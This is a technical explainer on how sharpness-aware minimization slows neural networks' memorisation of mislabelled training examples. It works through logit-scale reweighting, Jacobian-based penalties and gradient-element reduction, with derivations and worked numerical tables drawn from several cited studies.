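Networks usually fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but it later predicted their wrong labels.

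They proved that a linear classifier goes through the same two phases. Their data form two clusters around opposite centres, in a space with slightly fewer dimensions than there are examples. At the start, the classifier is about equally wrong on every example, so all examples contribute about equally to the gradient, which points towards the correct separator because most labels are right. As the classifier improves, its predictions move closer to the correct labels and further from the wrong ones, so the correctly labelled examples contribute less to the gradient and the mislabelled ones contribute more. Eventually the mislabelled examples dominate, and the classifier memorises every wrong label, using the many directions in a high-dimensional space that are unrelated to the classes.

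Suppose 60 examples are clean and 40 are noisy. If each contributes 0.5 at first, the clean examples contribute 30 in total and the noisy ones 20. Once a typical clean example contributes 0.05 and a typical noisy one 0.73, the totals are about 3 and 29.

Something similar happens in neural networks. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, found that similar inputs produce gradients in similar directions when training begins, and that flipping a label reverses the direction. The combined gradient of a class's noisy examples therefore points almost exactly opposite to that of its clean examples, and the clean majority cancels it. At first, the loss on individual noisy examples goes up. As the network fits the clean examples, the cancellation weakens and the error on new data, which had been falling, starts to rise.

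The harm from training past peak accuracy is clearest in theory. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied linear classifiers with enough dimensions to fit any labels, on data whose labels are partly random. For a broad class of such problems, gradient descent stopped at the right time comes close to the lowest possible error rate with a number of examples that grows only polynomially, while any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many. The right stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the result concerns the best accuracy reached during training.

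Networks do not always learn clean examples first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113 and found that accuracy on the noisy labels rose slightly before accuracy on the clean ones. They saw a similar order with a three-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They computed every gradient over the full training set and suggest that noisy examples can then receive a larger signal per example. The arithmetic task may also give the clean majority little initial advantage, since examples with the same answer have no obvious similarity, but that would not explain the MNIST result. An explanation of SAM that relies on early learning therefore applies only where the network learns clean examples first.

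### Logit scale and network Jacobian

Baek and colleagues split each example's gradient into two factors. In a problem with two classes, the label t is +1 or −1 and the model predicts the sign of its output f(w, x). With the logistic loss, −log σ(t·f), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), the chain rule gives

−∇ℓ = t · σ(−t·f(w, x)) · ∇f(w, x)

The factor σ(−t·f), called the logit scale, is the probability that the model gives to the class other than the label. It is near 0 for a well-fitted example and near 1 for a badly misfit one. The network Jacobian ∇f is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. With more than two classes, the logit scale is a vector, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label.

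SAM computes its gradient at shifted weights, which can change both factors. In a linear model, however, f(w, x) = ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of each weight times its input. The derivative with respect to w is x, whatever the weights are. Any difference between SAM and plain gradient descent must therefore come from the logit scale.

### How 1-SAM changes the logit scale

The loss gradient for one example is −tσ(−t⟨w, x⟩)x. 1-SAM rescales it to length ρ, which removes the logit scale and leaves the shift

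ε = −ρt·x/‖x‖

The example's margin is z = t⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the model agrees with the label. At the shifted weights the margin becomes

t⟨w + ε, x⟩ = t⟨w, x⟩ − ρ‖x‖

since t² = 1. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already noted that the worst possible shift lowers the margin by exactly ρ‖x‖, regardless of w. SAM's one-step search therefore finds the true maximum here. The 1-SAM update for the example is proportional to

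tσ(−t⟨w, x⟩ + ρ‖x‖)x

Writing C for ρ‖x‖, 1-SAM multiplies the example's gradient by

σ(−z + C)/σ(−z) = (1 + e^z)/(1 + e^(z−C))

This ratio is always above 1, so 1-SAM enlarges every gradient. It also increases with z, as its derivative shows:

e^z(1 − e^(−C))/(1 + e^(z−C))²

The derivative is positive whenever C is positive, so for inputs of the same length, 1-SAM enlarges the gradients of low-loss examples by a larger factor than those of high-loss examples. The ratio approaches 1 for badly fitted examples and e^C for very well fitted ones. The table gives values for C = 1.

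| Margin z | Logit scale, gradient descent | Logit scale, 1-SAM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 1.03 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 2.51 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 2.69 |

For a clean example that the model has fitted, with z = 3, and a noisy one that it has not, with z = −1, 1-SAM multiplies the clean example's gradient by about 2.5 and the noisy one's by about 1.2. This raises the ratio of the clean gradient to the noisy one from 0.065 to 0.135. The noisy example still contributes over seven times as much as the clean one, so 1-SAM only delays the point at which noisy examples dominate the gradient.

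1-SAM favours correctly labelled examples only once early learning has given them larger margins. At zero weights every margin is zero, and 1-SAM enlarges the gradients of all inputs of equal length by the same factor. If the model later memorises a mislabelled example, that example also has a large margin, and 1-SAM enlarges its gradient just as much, because the formula doesn't depend on whether a label is correct.

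Liu, Razavian and colleagues concluded that a method should keep the contribution of clean examples large and neutralise that of noisy ones, and they designed a penalty that does both. The logit-scale effect of 1-SAM does only the first. Luong and colleagues regard up-weighting as an incomplete explanation because SAM also enlarges noisy gradients.

### An experiment with artificial data

Baek and colleagues tested the effect on artificial data with 1,000 dimensions. The first coordinate is 2 for one class and −2 for the other. The remaining 999 are random noise and form a vector of length about 1. They drew 500 training examples, gave 40% of them the wrong label, and measured accuracy on 1,000 correctly labelled test examples. They trained on all 500 examples at every step, with a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay.

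The best test accuracy rose steadily as ρ increased from 0, which is plain gradient descent, to 0.18. The ratio of the average clean gradient to the average noisy gradient also fell more slowly during training when ρ was larger, as the formula predicts. Because the Jacobian is constant, the gain can only come from the logit scale.

The reweighting in this experiment was milder than in the table. Each input has a length of about √5, or 2.24, so even ρ = 0.18 gives C ≈ 0.4. For the two examples above, the clean-to-noisy ratio would rise only from 0.065 to 0.086.

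Baek and colleagues did not prove that this reweighting raises the peak in test accuracy. They state that it follows by induction from the result for a single step. A rough calculation suggests how it could happen. Suppose that only the first coordinate affects the margins, so that every clean example has margin m and every noisy one −m. The weight on the first coordinate grows as long as the clean examples contribute more than the noisy ones, that is, while

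0.6σ(C − m) > 0.4σ(C + m)

Under gradient descent, C = 0 and the two sides balance at m = 0.41, where the model gives the true class a probability of 60%, equal to the share of correct labels. The balance moves to m = 0.50 with C = 0.4 and to m = 0.73 with C = 1. The useful weight therefore grows further under 1-SAM before the noisy examples stop it. Test accuracy in this problem depends on the size of that weight relative to the length of the vector of the other 999 weights, which contain the random starting values and anything the model has memorised. Peak test accuracy should therefore be higher with 1-SAM, provided that it does not enlarge those other weights by as much.

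As ρ approaches infinity, the logit scale of every example approaches 1. The update then becomes the mean of tx (each input multiplied by its label) over the training set, regardless of how well the model fits each example. Because 60% of the labels are right and 40% are wrong, the first coordinate of this mean is (0.6 − 0.4) × 2 = 0.4. The noise in the other coordinates mostly averages out, to a length of about 1/√500, or 0.045. With more examples, the mean approaches the best possible classifier, which uses only the first coordinate. Ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights) gives the same direction as this mean when its penalty is very large.

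Gradient descent starting from zero weights takes its first step in this same direction, because every logit scale is then one half. After that step it is as accurate as 1-SAM with an unlimited radius, so from a zero start 1-SAM with an unlimited radius cannot reach a higher peak and can only stay near it for longer. Random starting weights take many updates to outweigh, which gives an advantage to a method whose updates keep pointing in a good direction. Baek and colleagues used random starting weights but mention that the curves were similar from a zero start. That is hard to reconcile with a peak accuracy that keeps rising as the radius grows without limit, unless they meant only the general shape of the curves.

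Other versions of the experiment gave similar results. 1-SAM still improved accuracy when there were more training examples than dimensions, so the benefit did not require a model large enough to fit every label. Higher learning rates slightly improved the best accuracy of both methods.

### Why full-batch SAM lacks the effect

With full-batch SAM, the change in an example's margin depends on all the other examples too. Write sⱼ for the logit scale of example j. The shared shift lowers the margin of example i by

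(ρ/(n‖∇L‖)) · Σⱼ sⱼtᵢtⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩

Baek and colleagues simplified this by assuming that the noise coordinates of different examples are orthogonal. On the artificial data, the sum then has two parts. The first comes from the shared first coordinate and is 4S for a clean example and −4S for a noisy one, where S is the total logit scale of the clean examples minus that of the noisy ones. The second comes from the example's own noise and is about sᵢ.

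Early in training, S is positive. The shift lowers the margins of clean examples and raises those of noisy ones, so full-batch SAM favours the clean examples at first. Once the noisy examples dominate the gradient, S is negative and the first part has the opposite effect. Full-batch SAM then strengthens the noisy examples when 1-SAM would support the clean ones. The second part lowers the margins of high-loss examples the most, so it does not guarantee a preference for low-loss ones. In their derivation, Baek and colleagues treat the first part as the same for every example and miss the change of sign, but they also conclude that the preference for clean examples is limited to the first steps.

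The second part is also very small. When the clean and noisy contributions balance, S is zero and only this part remains. If the logit scales are similar, it lowers a margin by about ρ/√500, or 0.045ρ, whereas 1-SAM lowers every margin by 2.24ρ, 50 times as much.

The experiments are consistent with this analysis. Full-batch SAM improved best accuracy little unless Baek and colleagues made ρ very large, in one case 100,000, and even then the gains came in the first few steps. With a large ρ, full-batch SAM ended training at a flatter solution, measured by the total curvature of the loss, but had lower test accuracy. The researchers found no correlation between flatness and test accuracy in this problem.

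Luo and colleagues found that a shift computed from the whole training set still failed to improve accuracy on new data when they did not rescale the gradient. Rescaling therefore does not explain why full-batch SAM fails.

### Assumptions behind the argument

The comparison between clean and noisy examples assumes inputs of equal length, because C = ρ‖x‖ is larger for longer inputs. Lengths vary by only a few per cent in the artificial data, but they can differ more in real data, where a long noisy input could gain more weight than a short clean one. This effect is limited because 1-SAM can never multiply the gradient of an example with a negative margin by more than 2. At z = −1 the limit is 1.37, and a clean example with z = 3 gains more than that if its own C is above about 0.33. The largest radius in the experiment gives C ≈ 0.4, so for most of the radii tested, a clean example with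 this margin could gain less than a noisy one if their lengths differed enough.

Random label flips also matter because they make a low loss a good sign that a label is right. Human annotators tend to mislabel ambiguous images, and the model may easily predict the same wrong label, so these examples can have a low loss while a correctly labelled but unusual image has a high one. 1-SAM would then give extra weight to the mislabelled example. The drop in SAM's accuracy under image-dependent and human errors is consistent with this, although those errors make the task harder for other methods too.

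With two classes, the clean examples must also be in the majority. If more than half of the labels are wrong, the label-weighted mean points towards the wrong answer, and 1-SAM would reinforce the mistake. With more classes, the right label only has to be the most common one.

The most restrictive assumption is that the Jacobian is constant. This holds exactly in a linear model but not in a deep network, where Baek and colleagues found that the logit-scale effect explains very little of SAM's advantage.

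## What changes in deep networks, and where does the weight-norm penalty come from?

In a deep network the Jacobian depends on the weights, so SAM's shift changes both factors of an example's gradient, the logit scale and the Jacobian. Baek and colleagues separated the two effects with two variants of 1-SAM, each of which applies the shift to only one factor. For a problem with two classes, their updates for one example are proportional to:

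- L-SAM: tσ(−t·f(w + ε, x)) · ∇f(w, x)
- J-SAM: tσ(−t·f(w, x)) · ∇f(w + ε, x)

L-SAM keeps the up-weighting of low-loss examples and uses the ordinary Jacobian. J-SAM gives each example the logit scale it has in SGD and takes only the Jacobian from the shifted weights. In a linear model, L-SAM would be identical to 1-SAM, and J-SAM would be identical to plain gradient descent.

### The Jacobian carries almost all of the gain

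Baek and colleagues ran both variants on ResNet-18 with 30% label noise and ρ = 0.01, the same setup in which 1-SAM had its 17-point lead.

| Method | Best accuracy | Gain over SGD |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5% | – |
| L-SAM | 54.1% | 1.7 |
| J-SAM | 69.2% | 16.7 |
| 1-SAM | 69.5% | 17.0 |

Removing the reweighting from 1-SAM lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, while removing the change to the Jacobian lowers it by more than 15. This pattern does not require depth, since it also appeared in two small networks with a single hidden layer of 500 units, one purely linear and the other with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.

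The reweighting still occurs in these networks. Baek and colleagues found that the shift enlarged the logit scale more for clean examples than for noisy ones, as in the linear model. But the reweighting is probably too weak to matter. To first order, the shift lowers an example's margin by ρJ, where J = ‖∇f‖ is the length of the Jacobian, so it can multiply the logit scale by at most about e^(ρJ). With ρ = 0.01, J would have to be about 70 for this factor to reach 2.

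The experiment tested L-SAM only at the radius that worked best for 1-SAM. On the artificial data, reweighting helped more as the radius grew, so L-SAM might have done better with a larger one. The experiment therefore shows that reweighting contributes little to 1-SAM at that radius, but not whether stronger reweighting would help a deep network.

The result overturned an earlier explanation. According to Baek and colleagues, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had analysed linear models similarly in an earlier version of their work and attributed the robustness of neural networks to the logit scale too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's published paper discusses label noise without this explanation. In a workshop version of their own study, Baek and colleagues had reported that neural networks treated clean and noisy examples much as linear models did. That observation was correct, since the reweighting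 is easy to measure in a deep network, but only the intervention showed that it makes little difference to accuracy.

Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) made a similar split in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*. They divided the gradient of SAM's slope penalty into a part that acts through the logits (the network's raw outputs) and a part that acts through the Jacobian. The two parts were of similar size for most of training in image networks, but the logit part dominated in language models, where SAM did worse than AdamW, the usual optimiser for such models. Singh and colleagues then dropped the logit part to get Functional-SAM, which is J-SAM with one shift per batch. In a model with 2 million weights, the loss on held-out text was 3.90 with AdamW, 3.91 with SAM and 3.88 with Functional-SAM. These differences are small, but repeated runs varied only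 in about the fourth decimal place.

Singh and colleagues argue that the logit part can lower sharpness without improving the network, by making it overconfident whether or not its answer is right. They did not add wrong labels, so their result concerns SAM's general benefit, but it suggests that the Jacobian's importance is not limited to one noisy image data set.

### The penalty in a two-layer linear network

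To find out what the shifted Jacobian does, Baek and colleagues analysed the simplest network in which it can change:

f = ⟨v, Wx⟩

The matrix W turns the input x into hidden activations z = Wx, and the last-layer weights v combine these into a single output. The J-SAM update follows in four steps.

1. The Jacobian has one block for each layer, z for v and vxᵀ for W. (The entry of vxᵀ in row k and column j is v_k times x_j.) Its length is J = √(‖z‖² + ‖v‖²‖x‖²).
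2. The loss gradient is −tσ(−tf) times the Jacobian. Rescaling it to length ρ removes the logit scale and leaves the shifts −ρtz/J for v and −ρtvxᵀ/J for W.
3. At the shifted weights, the Jacobian's block for W contains the shifted v and becomes (v − ρtz/J)xᵀ. The block for v contains the shifted W and becomes z − ρt‖x‖²v/J, because xᵀx = ‖x‖².
4. Multiplying both blocks by the original factor tσ(−tf), and using t² = 1, gives the update directions:

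for W: tσ(−tf)·vxᵀ − (ρσ(−tf)/J)·zxᵀ

for v: tσ(−tf)·z − (ρσ(−tf)/J)·‖x‖²v

The first term on each line is the ordinary SGD update, and the second is new. Since zxᵀ is the derivative of ½‖z‖² with respect to W, the new term for W pulls the activations towards zero. The new term for v pulls the last-layer weights towards zero, as weight decay would. J-SAM therefore acts like SGD with one penalty on the activations and another on the last-layer weights, and the strengths of both penalties change during training.

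The two pulls together equal ρσ(−tf) times the gradient of J, which is zxᵀ/J with respect to W and ‖x‖²v/J with respect to v. J-SAM penalises the length of the Jacobian, which in this network depends on the activations and the last-layer weights. In any smooth network, a first-order expansion of the shifted Jacobian gives the same pull on J, although J then depends on every layer in a more complicated way.

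A short Jacobian also forces a small output. The sum ‖z‖² + ‖v‖²‖x‖² is at least 2‖z‖‖v‖‖x‖, and the output f = ⟨v, z⟩ cannot exceed ‖v‖‖z‖ in size. It follows that

|f| ≤ J²/(2‖x‖)

so a network that keeps J small cannot produce large outputs.

Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, had derived nearly the same effect on the hidden layer for a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error. Starting from the slope penalty ρ‖∇ℓ‖, they found that every SAM update contains a component that lowers the inputs of the active hidden units. Its strength is proportional to ρ√ℓ/‖∇f‖, and the corresponding factor in Baek and colleagues' result is ρσ(−tf)/J. Both √ℓ and σ(−tf) measure how badly the network fits the example, so the effect does not depend on one loss function.

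### One hidden unit by hand

Suppose the network has one input and one hidden unit, with v = 2, w = 1 and x = 1. The label is t = 1, and ρ = 0.1.

- The activation is z = 1 and the output is f = 2, so the network already classifies the example correctly. Its logit scale is σ(−2) = 0.119.
- The length of the Jacobian is J = √(1 + 4) = 2.236.
- The shifts are −0.1 × 1/2.236 = −0.045 for v and −0.1 × 2/2.236 = −0.089 for w. The shifted weights are 1.955 and 0.911.
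- SGD would change w in proportion to 0.119 × 2 = 0.238, and v in proportion to 0.119 × 1 = 0.119.
- J-SAM uses the shifted weights in these products, which gives 0.119 × 1.955 = 0.233 for w and 0.119 × 0.911 = 0.109 for v.

The differences from SGD are 0.005 for w and 0.011 for v. These match the formula's predictions, since ρσ(−tf)/J is 0.0053. L-SAM and 1-SAM also require the logit scale at the shifted weights, which rises to 0.144 because the output there is 1.78.

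| Method | Update of w | Update of v |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.238 | 0.119 |
| L-SAM | 0.289 | 0.144 |
| J-SAM | 0.233 | 0.109 |
| 1-SAM | 0.282 | 0.131 |

L-SAM makes the update 21% larger but keeps its direction. J-SAM makes the update slightly smaller and changes its direction, because it slows the larger weight v more than w. The two changes partly oppose each other here, and Singh and colleagues measured the same kind of opposition in real networks through most of training.

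Now suppose the same input has the wrong label, t = −1. The logit scale is σ(2) = 0.881, so both pulls are 7.4 times as strong, 0.039 on w and 0.079 on v. They also point the same way as the SGD update, because fitting the wrong label requires a lower output, and shrinking v and w lowers it. J-SAM changes v by −0.960, while SGD would change it by −0.881.

In a single step, then, J-SAM helps the wrong label a little and holds back the right one. 1-SAM has the opposite effect in a linear model. If the Jacobian effect favours clean examples, it must do so over many steps, through accumulated changes in the size of the weights and outputs.

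### How the pull differs from weight decay

Weight decay pulls on a weight in proportion to its size, however well the network fits the data. J-SAM's pull is multiplied by the logit scale, so it is strongest on badly fitted examples and fades as the network fits them. If v in the worked example grows from 2 to 5, the output rises to 5 and the logit scale drops to 0.007. The pull on v falls from 0.011 to 0.0007, whereas weight decay would pull 2.5 times as hard as before.

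The example's own gradient contains the same logit scale, so it shrinks along with the pull. In the worked example, the pull on v is about 9% of the SGD update at v = 2 and 10% at v = 5. The pull slows the growth of the weights throughout training but vanishes once the network fits every label, right or wrong, so we wouldn't expect it to prevent memorisation indefinitely. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 with 60% label noise, SAM was clearly more accurate than standard training during the run, but it too began to fit the wrong labels later.

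The pull on the first layer is also more selective than weight decay. It contains zxᵀ = Wxxᵀ, so it acts on W only through the activations Wx that the training inputs produce. If a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, its weights have no effect on Wx and J-SAM never shrinks them, whereas weight decay does.

For this reason, "weight-norm penalty" is an imprecise name for the effect. To test their analysis, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on data generated by a network with three hidden units. The weight norm rose as they increased ρ, the opposite of what weight decay would do. But at ρ = 0.6, only 10 of the 100 units were active on any training example. SAM lowered the activations by pushing most units into the range where they output zero, which does not require small weights.

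In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the same radius, 77% of the units in the last block were active, compared with 100% after standard training. A vision transformer, a different kind of image network, showed no such decline, so the mechanism is not universal.

Baek and colleagues measured the two quantities in their formula, the norm of the last-layer weights and the norm of the activations that feed into them. Both were much smaller in a ResNet-18 trained with SAM than in one trained with SGD. This agrees with the two-layer analysis, and it does not conflict with the rising weight norm in the small ReLU network, because the last layer is only a small part of ResNet-18. The measurements do not settle whether SAM selects solutions with a small overall norm.

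### Why small outputs help with wrong labels

Baek and colleagues propose that small activations and last-layer weights help because they limit the network's outputs. With K classes, the network produces K logits. If no two of them differ by more than C, the loss on any example lies between

log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−C)) and log(1 + (K − 1)e^C)

Baek and colleagues state these limits for an output vector of length at most C. That condition is slightly too weak, because two logits in such a vector can differ by up to 1.41C, but the argument is the same. The table gives the limits for ten classes. Its last two columns show the probability the network assigns to classes other than the label, which plays the role of the logit scale.

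| C | Lowest loss | Highest loss | Logit scale at lowest loss | Logit scale at highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 3.24 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 5.20 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 7.20 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 12.20 | 0.0004 | 1.00 |

With C = 10, a clean example that the network fits perfectly contributes almost nothing to the gradient, while a noisy example that it fails to fit contributes fully. With C = 3, the clean example still contributes about a third as much as the noisy one. The network can classify all the clean examples correctly at either value of C, because accuracy depends only on which logit is largest.

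Baek and colleagues mention two benefits: clean losses cannot vanish, and noisy losses cannot grow without limit. The table suggests that the first matters far more to training. The logit scale of a noisy example never exceeds 1, so limiting its loss hardly changes its gradient, whereas the contribution of a well-fitted clean example varies by a factor of nearly 2,000 between C = 1 and C = 10. Baek and colleagues call this an implicit up-weighting of clean examples. It resembles the explicit up-weighting in linear models but comes from the size of the outputs rather than the shift in a single update.

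Their measurements fit this account. They compared methods at points where the gap between training accuracy on clean and noisy examples was the same, so that no method was further along than another. Until that gap peaked, the loss on clean examples relative to noisy ones was higher with 1-SAM and J-SAM, which both change the Jacobian, than with SGD and L-SAM. Clean examples also contributed relatively more to the update. But the measurements show only that balanced losses and better accuracy occur together.

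### Adding the two penalties to ordinary training

A more direct test is to leave out SAM and impose the penalties explicitly. Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with SGD on the objective

L(w) + γ_z · (average of ‖z‖) + γ_v‖v‖²

where z is now the activation vector that enters the last layer and v stands for the last-layer weights. The constants γ_z and γ_v set the strength of each penalty. The activation term uses the length and not its square because dividing by J, as the formula does, makes the pull more like a penalty on length.

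With 30% label noise, the penalty raised best accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8%, closing about half of the gap to 1-SAM. Since the penalised network was trained without a weight shift, this is good evidence that limiting the last layer and its inputs causes some of 1-SAM's improvement. The penalty also takes much less compute than 1-SAM, though Baek and colleagues intended it as an illustration, not a practical method.

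Without label noise, the same penalties raised accuracy by only about 1 point, even with tuned strengths, and accuracy then fell as training continued. Comparing these gains with 1-SAM's lead gives a rough idea of how much of that lead the penalties explain.

| Percentage points | 30% label noise | No label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of 1-SAM over SGD | 17.0 | 8 |
| Gain from the two penalties | 8.3 | 1 |
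| Remaining gap to 1-SAM | 8.7 | 7 |

The remaining gap is almost the same in both columns. If the effects are additive, the penalties account for about 7 of the 9 points by which label noise widens 1-SAM's lead, and most of the gap they leave is an advantage that 1-SAM has even when every label is right. This calculation uses rounded figures for one network, and the effects may not be additive. Still, it suggests that the penalties may capture most of what is specific to wrong labels, which is better support for the explanation than "half the gap" implies.

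### What the other half might be

J-SAM alone recovers nearly all of 1-SAM's lead, so the part that the explicit penalties miss must also come mainly from the Jacobian. The simplest explanation is that J-SAM has the same penalising effect in earlier layers. Baek and colleagues penalised only the last layer and its inputs, but Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the length of a deep network's Jacobian depends on the activations of all layers. The explicit penalties also had constant strengths, whereas the strength of J-SAM's effect varies with how well the network fits each example. Penalising every layer, or scaling the penalties by the logit scale, would test these possibilities.

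SAM may also change which features a network learns. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) studied data with an easy feature and a hard one, either of which was enough to predict the label. SGD learned the easy feature well and the hard one poorly, while SAM learned both. They also trained networks on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour and gender are correlated, and tested how well a simple classifier could predict gender, the harder feature, from each network's internal representation. The classifier's error was 20.9% for the network trained with SGD and 15.1% for the one trained with SAM.

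The two-layer derivation contains a similar mechanism. In the update for W, the shift replaces the last-layer weight v_k of hidden unit k with v_k − ρtz_k/J. If that unit already contributes strongly to the right answer, the shift usually shrinks its weight, and less of the gradient reaches the first-layer weights that feed it. Units that contribute little lose less. Springer and colleagues isolated this effect in a small artificial problem by shifting only the last layer, a version they call LSAM (unrelated to L-SAM). The shift reduced the effective learning rate of the easy feature and raised that of the hard one. It also weighted the training examples more evenly, which is an effect on the logit scale.

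When Springer and colleagues imposed each effect separately, both improved the hard feature by similar amounts, and together they matched the full benefit of shifting the last layer. The study measured the quality of a neglected feature on data with correct labels, which is a different task from the one where L-SAM gave a small gain, so the substantial role of example weights need not contradict that result. Springer and colleagues could not check the learning-rate effect directly in real networks, because these do not keep their features in separate units. Better features would help with or without wrong labels, so they could explain the remaining gap of 7 to 9 points, but no one has tested this.

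SAM also makes a network's features low-rank, meaning they vary along fewer independent dimensions, but this is a less likely explanation. Andriushchenko and colleagues forced the features into fewer dimensions without SAM on a task of matching images with captions. The error fell from 23.3% to 22.7% in one direction of matching but rose from 22.2% to 22.9% in the other. SAM lowered the two errors by 4.7 and 3.0 points.

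The timing of SAM's benefit on clean labels is another hint that SAM works through more than one mechanism. Andriushchenko and Flammarion switched between SAM and standard training partway through a run. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with SAM for up to the first 70% of epochs and then without it did no better than one that had never used SAM. Using SAM only near the end significantly improved accuracy. With wrong labels, the gain in best accuracy has to arise before the network memorises them. SAM's benefit on clean labels may therefore depend on a later stage of training than the benefit that the two penalties reproduce, although no study has run the switching experiment with wrong labels.

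Luong and colleagues look for the missing part of the explanation in individual entries of the gradient. They argue that SAM shrinks the entries in which noisy examples outweigh clean ones, which directly slows the learning of wrong labels.

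## Does it also hold back the learning of wrong labels?

In a linear model, 1-SAM enlarges the gradient of every example, including those with wrong labels. That alone should make the model learn wrong labels faster, yet networks trained with SAM memorise them more slowly than those trained with SGD. Luong and colleagues look for an explanation in the updates to individual weights. Each update sums the contributions of all the examples in the batch, and those with opposite signs partly cancel. If SAM adds more to the clean contribution than to the noisy one, the sum can shrink even though both contributions have grown.

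### Two examples and one weight

Consider a linear classifier with labels 0 and 1, where an output a = ⟨w, x⟩ gives class 1 the probability σ(a). A batch contains two images whose true class is 0. The clean one has the label 0 and the output a_c, and the noisy one has the label 1 and the output a_n. Both have the same value x_j for some feature j. Their contributions to the gradient for that feature's weight are:

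- clean: σ(a_c) · x_j
- noisy: −(1 − σ(a_n)) · x_j

The analysis covers the transitional phase of training, when the model has learned the clean examples and is starting to memorise the wrong labels. The model still assigns both images to class 0, so both outputs are negative. The clean image therefore contributes less than half of x_j to the weight's update and the mislabelled image contributes more than half, so the weight moves towards the wrong label.

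If the inputs have equal length, 1-SAM's shifts raise the clean output by C = ρ‖x‖ and lower the noisy output by the same amount. The ratio of the 1-SAM step to the SGD step is

r = (1 − σ(a_c + C) − σ(a_n − C)) / (1 − σ(a_c) − σ(a_n))

Luong and colleagues prove that 0 < r < 1 whenever C is positive, both outputs are negative and a_c > a_n − C. The weight then still moves towards the wrong label, but by a smaller step.

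With both outputs at −2 and C = 1:

- The clean contribution rises from 0.119 to 0.269, an increase of 0.150.
- The noisy contribution rises from 0.881 to 0.953, an increase of 0.072.
- The net step towards the wrong label falls from 0.762 to 0.684, about 0.90 of its former size.

The noisy contribution has little room to grow because it cannot exceed 1. The clean output, meanwhile, moves towards zero, where σ is steepest.

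The reduction is larger when clean examples outnumber noisy ones. With three clean examples and one noisy one, all with outputs of −2, the net step falls from 0.523 to 0.146, about 28% of its former size.

### The condition on the two outputs

The requirement a_c > a_n − C means that the model's confidence must not be much higher on the clean image than on the noisy one. Luong and colleagues assume that it is about equal on both. The condition is also exact, because SAM makes the net step larger if both outputs are negative and a_c is below a_n − C. The table gives four cases with C = 1.

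| Clean output | Noisy output | Net step, SGD | Net step, 1-SAM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 0.684 | 0.482 | 0.71 |
| −2 | −2 | 0.762 | 0.684 | 0.90 |
| −2 | −1 | 0.612 | 0.612 | 1.00 |
| −3 | −1 | 0.684 | 0.762 | 1.11 |

The last row is the pair used earlier to illustrate up-weighting. 1-SAM doubled the clean gradient relative to the noisy one, but the net step towards the wrong label still grew by 11%. Up-weighting clean examples therefore does not guarantee slower memorisation.

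Memorisation tends to push the outputs apart in this way, since the clean output keeps falling while the noisy one rises towards zero. The lemma is therefore most likely to fail as memorisation gets under way, especially if C is small. Having more clean examples than noisy ones partly offsets this. With three clean examples to one noisy one, the outputs in the last row give a ratio of 0.89.

### Tests in deep networks

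Luong and colleagues looked for the same effect in three deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise. At each update, they divided every element of the SAM gradient by the matching element of the SGD gradient. Throughout training, 35 to 45% of the elements had a ratio between 0 and 1, so SAM had shrunk them without changing their sign.

They then took the SGD gradient, kept only the reduced elements, and compared the result with the gradient of the noisy examples alone. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, peaked near 0.7 between epochs 150 and 175. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because clean examples contribute little late in training and most of the gradient comes from noisy ones. If all of it did, keeping a random 40% of the elements would already give a similarity of about √0.4, or 0.63.

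*Improving Resistance to Noisy Label Fitting by Reweighting Gradient in SAM* (Luong, Nguyen-Quang and Tran, 2024), an earlier version of the study, contains a more informative comparison. It covers only the elements in which the clean and noisy gradients had opposite signs, sorted by which gradient was larger. For roughly the first 25 epochs, SAM reduced a larger share of the elements where the clean gradient was larger. After that, it reduced a larger share of those where the noisy gradient was larger, eventually up to twice the share for the clean group. The reduction is therefore selective, but only once the network has learned many of the clean examples.

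To test whether the reduction matters, Luong and colleagues trained with SAM but replaced every reduced element with its SGD value. By the final epoch, the network had memorised nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% under unmodified SAM. Accuracy on the clean training examples was similar in both cases.

This variant also takes larger steps, because it uses the larger of the two gradients wherever they agree in sign. Some of the extra memorisation could come from step size alone. As a partial control in the 2024 version, Luong and colleagues undid SAM's amplification instead, using the smaller value wherever the signs agreed. In most networks, this raised memorisation less than undoing the reduction did, or by a similar amount. In DenseNet-121 it raised memorisation more, which step size cannot explain. Amplification seems to contribute to SAM's resistance too, by an amount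 that depends on the network.

### Does this conflict with the Jacobian account?

The lemma concerns a linear model, so it describes only an effect of the logit scale, but Baek and colleagues found that almost all of 1-SAM's gain in a deep network came from the shifted Jacobian.

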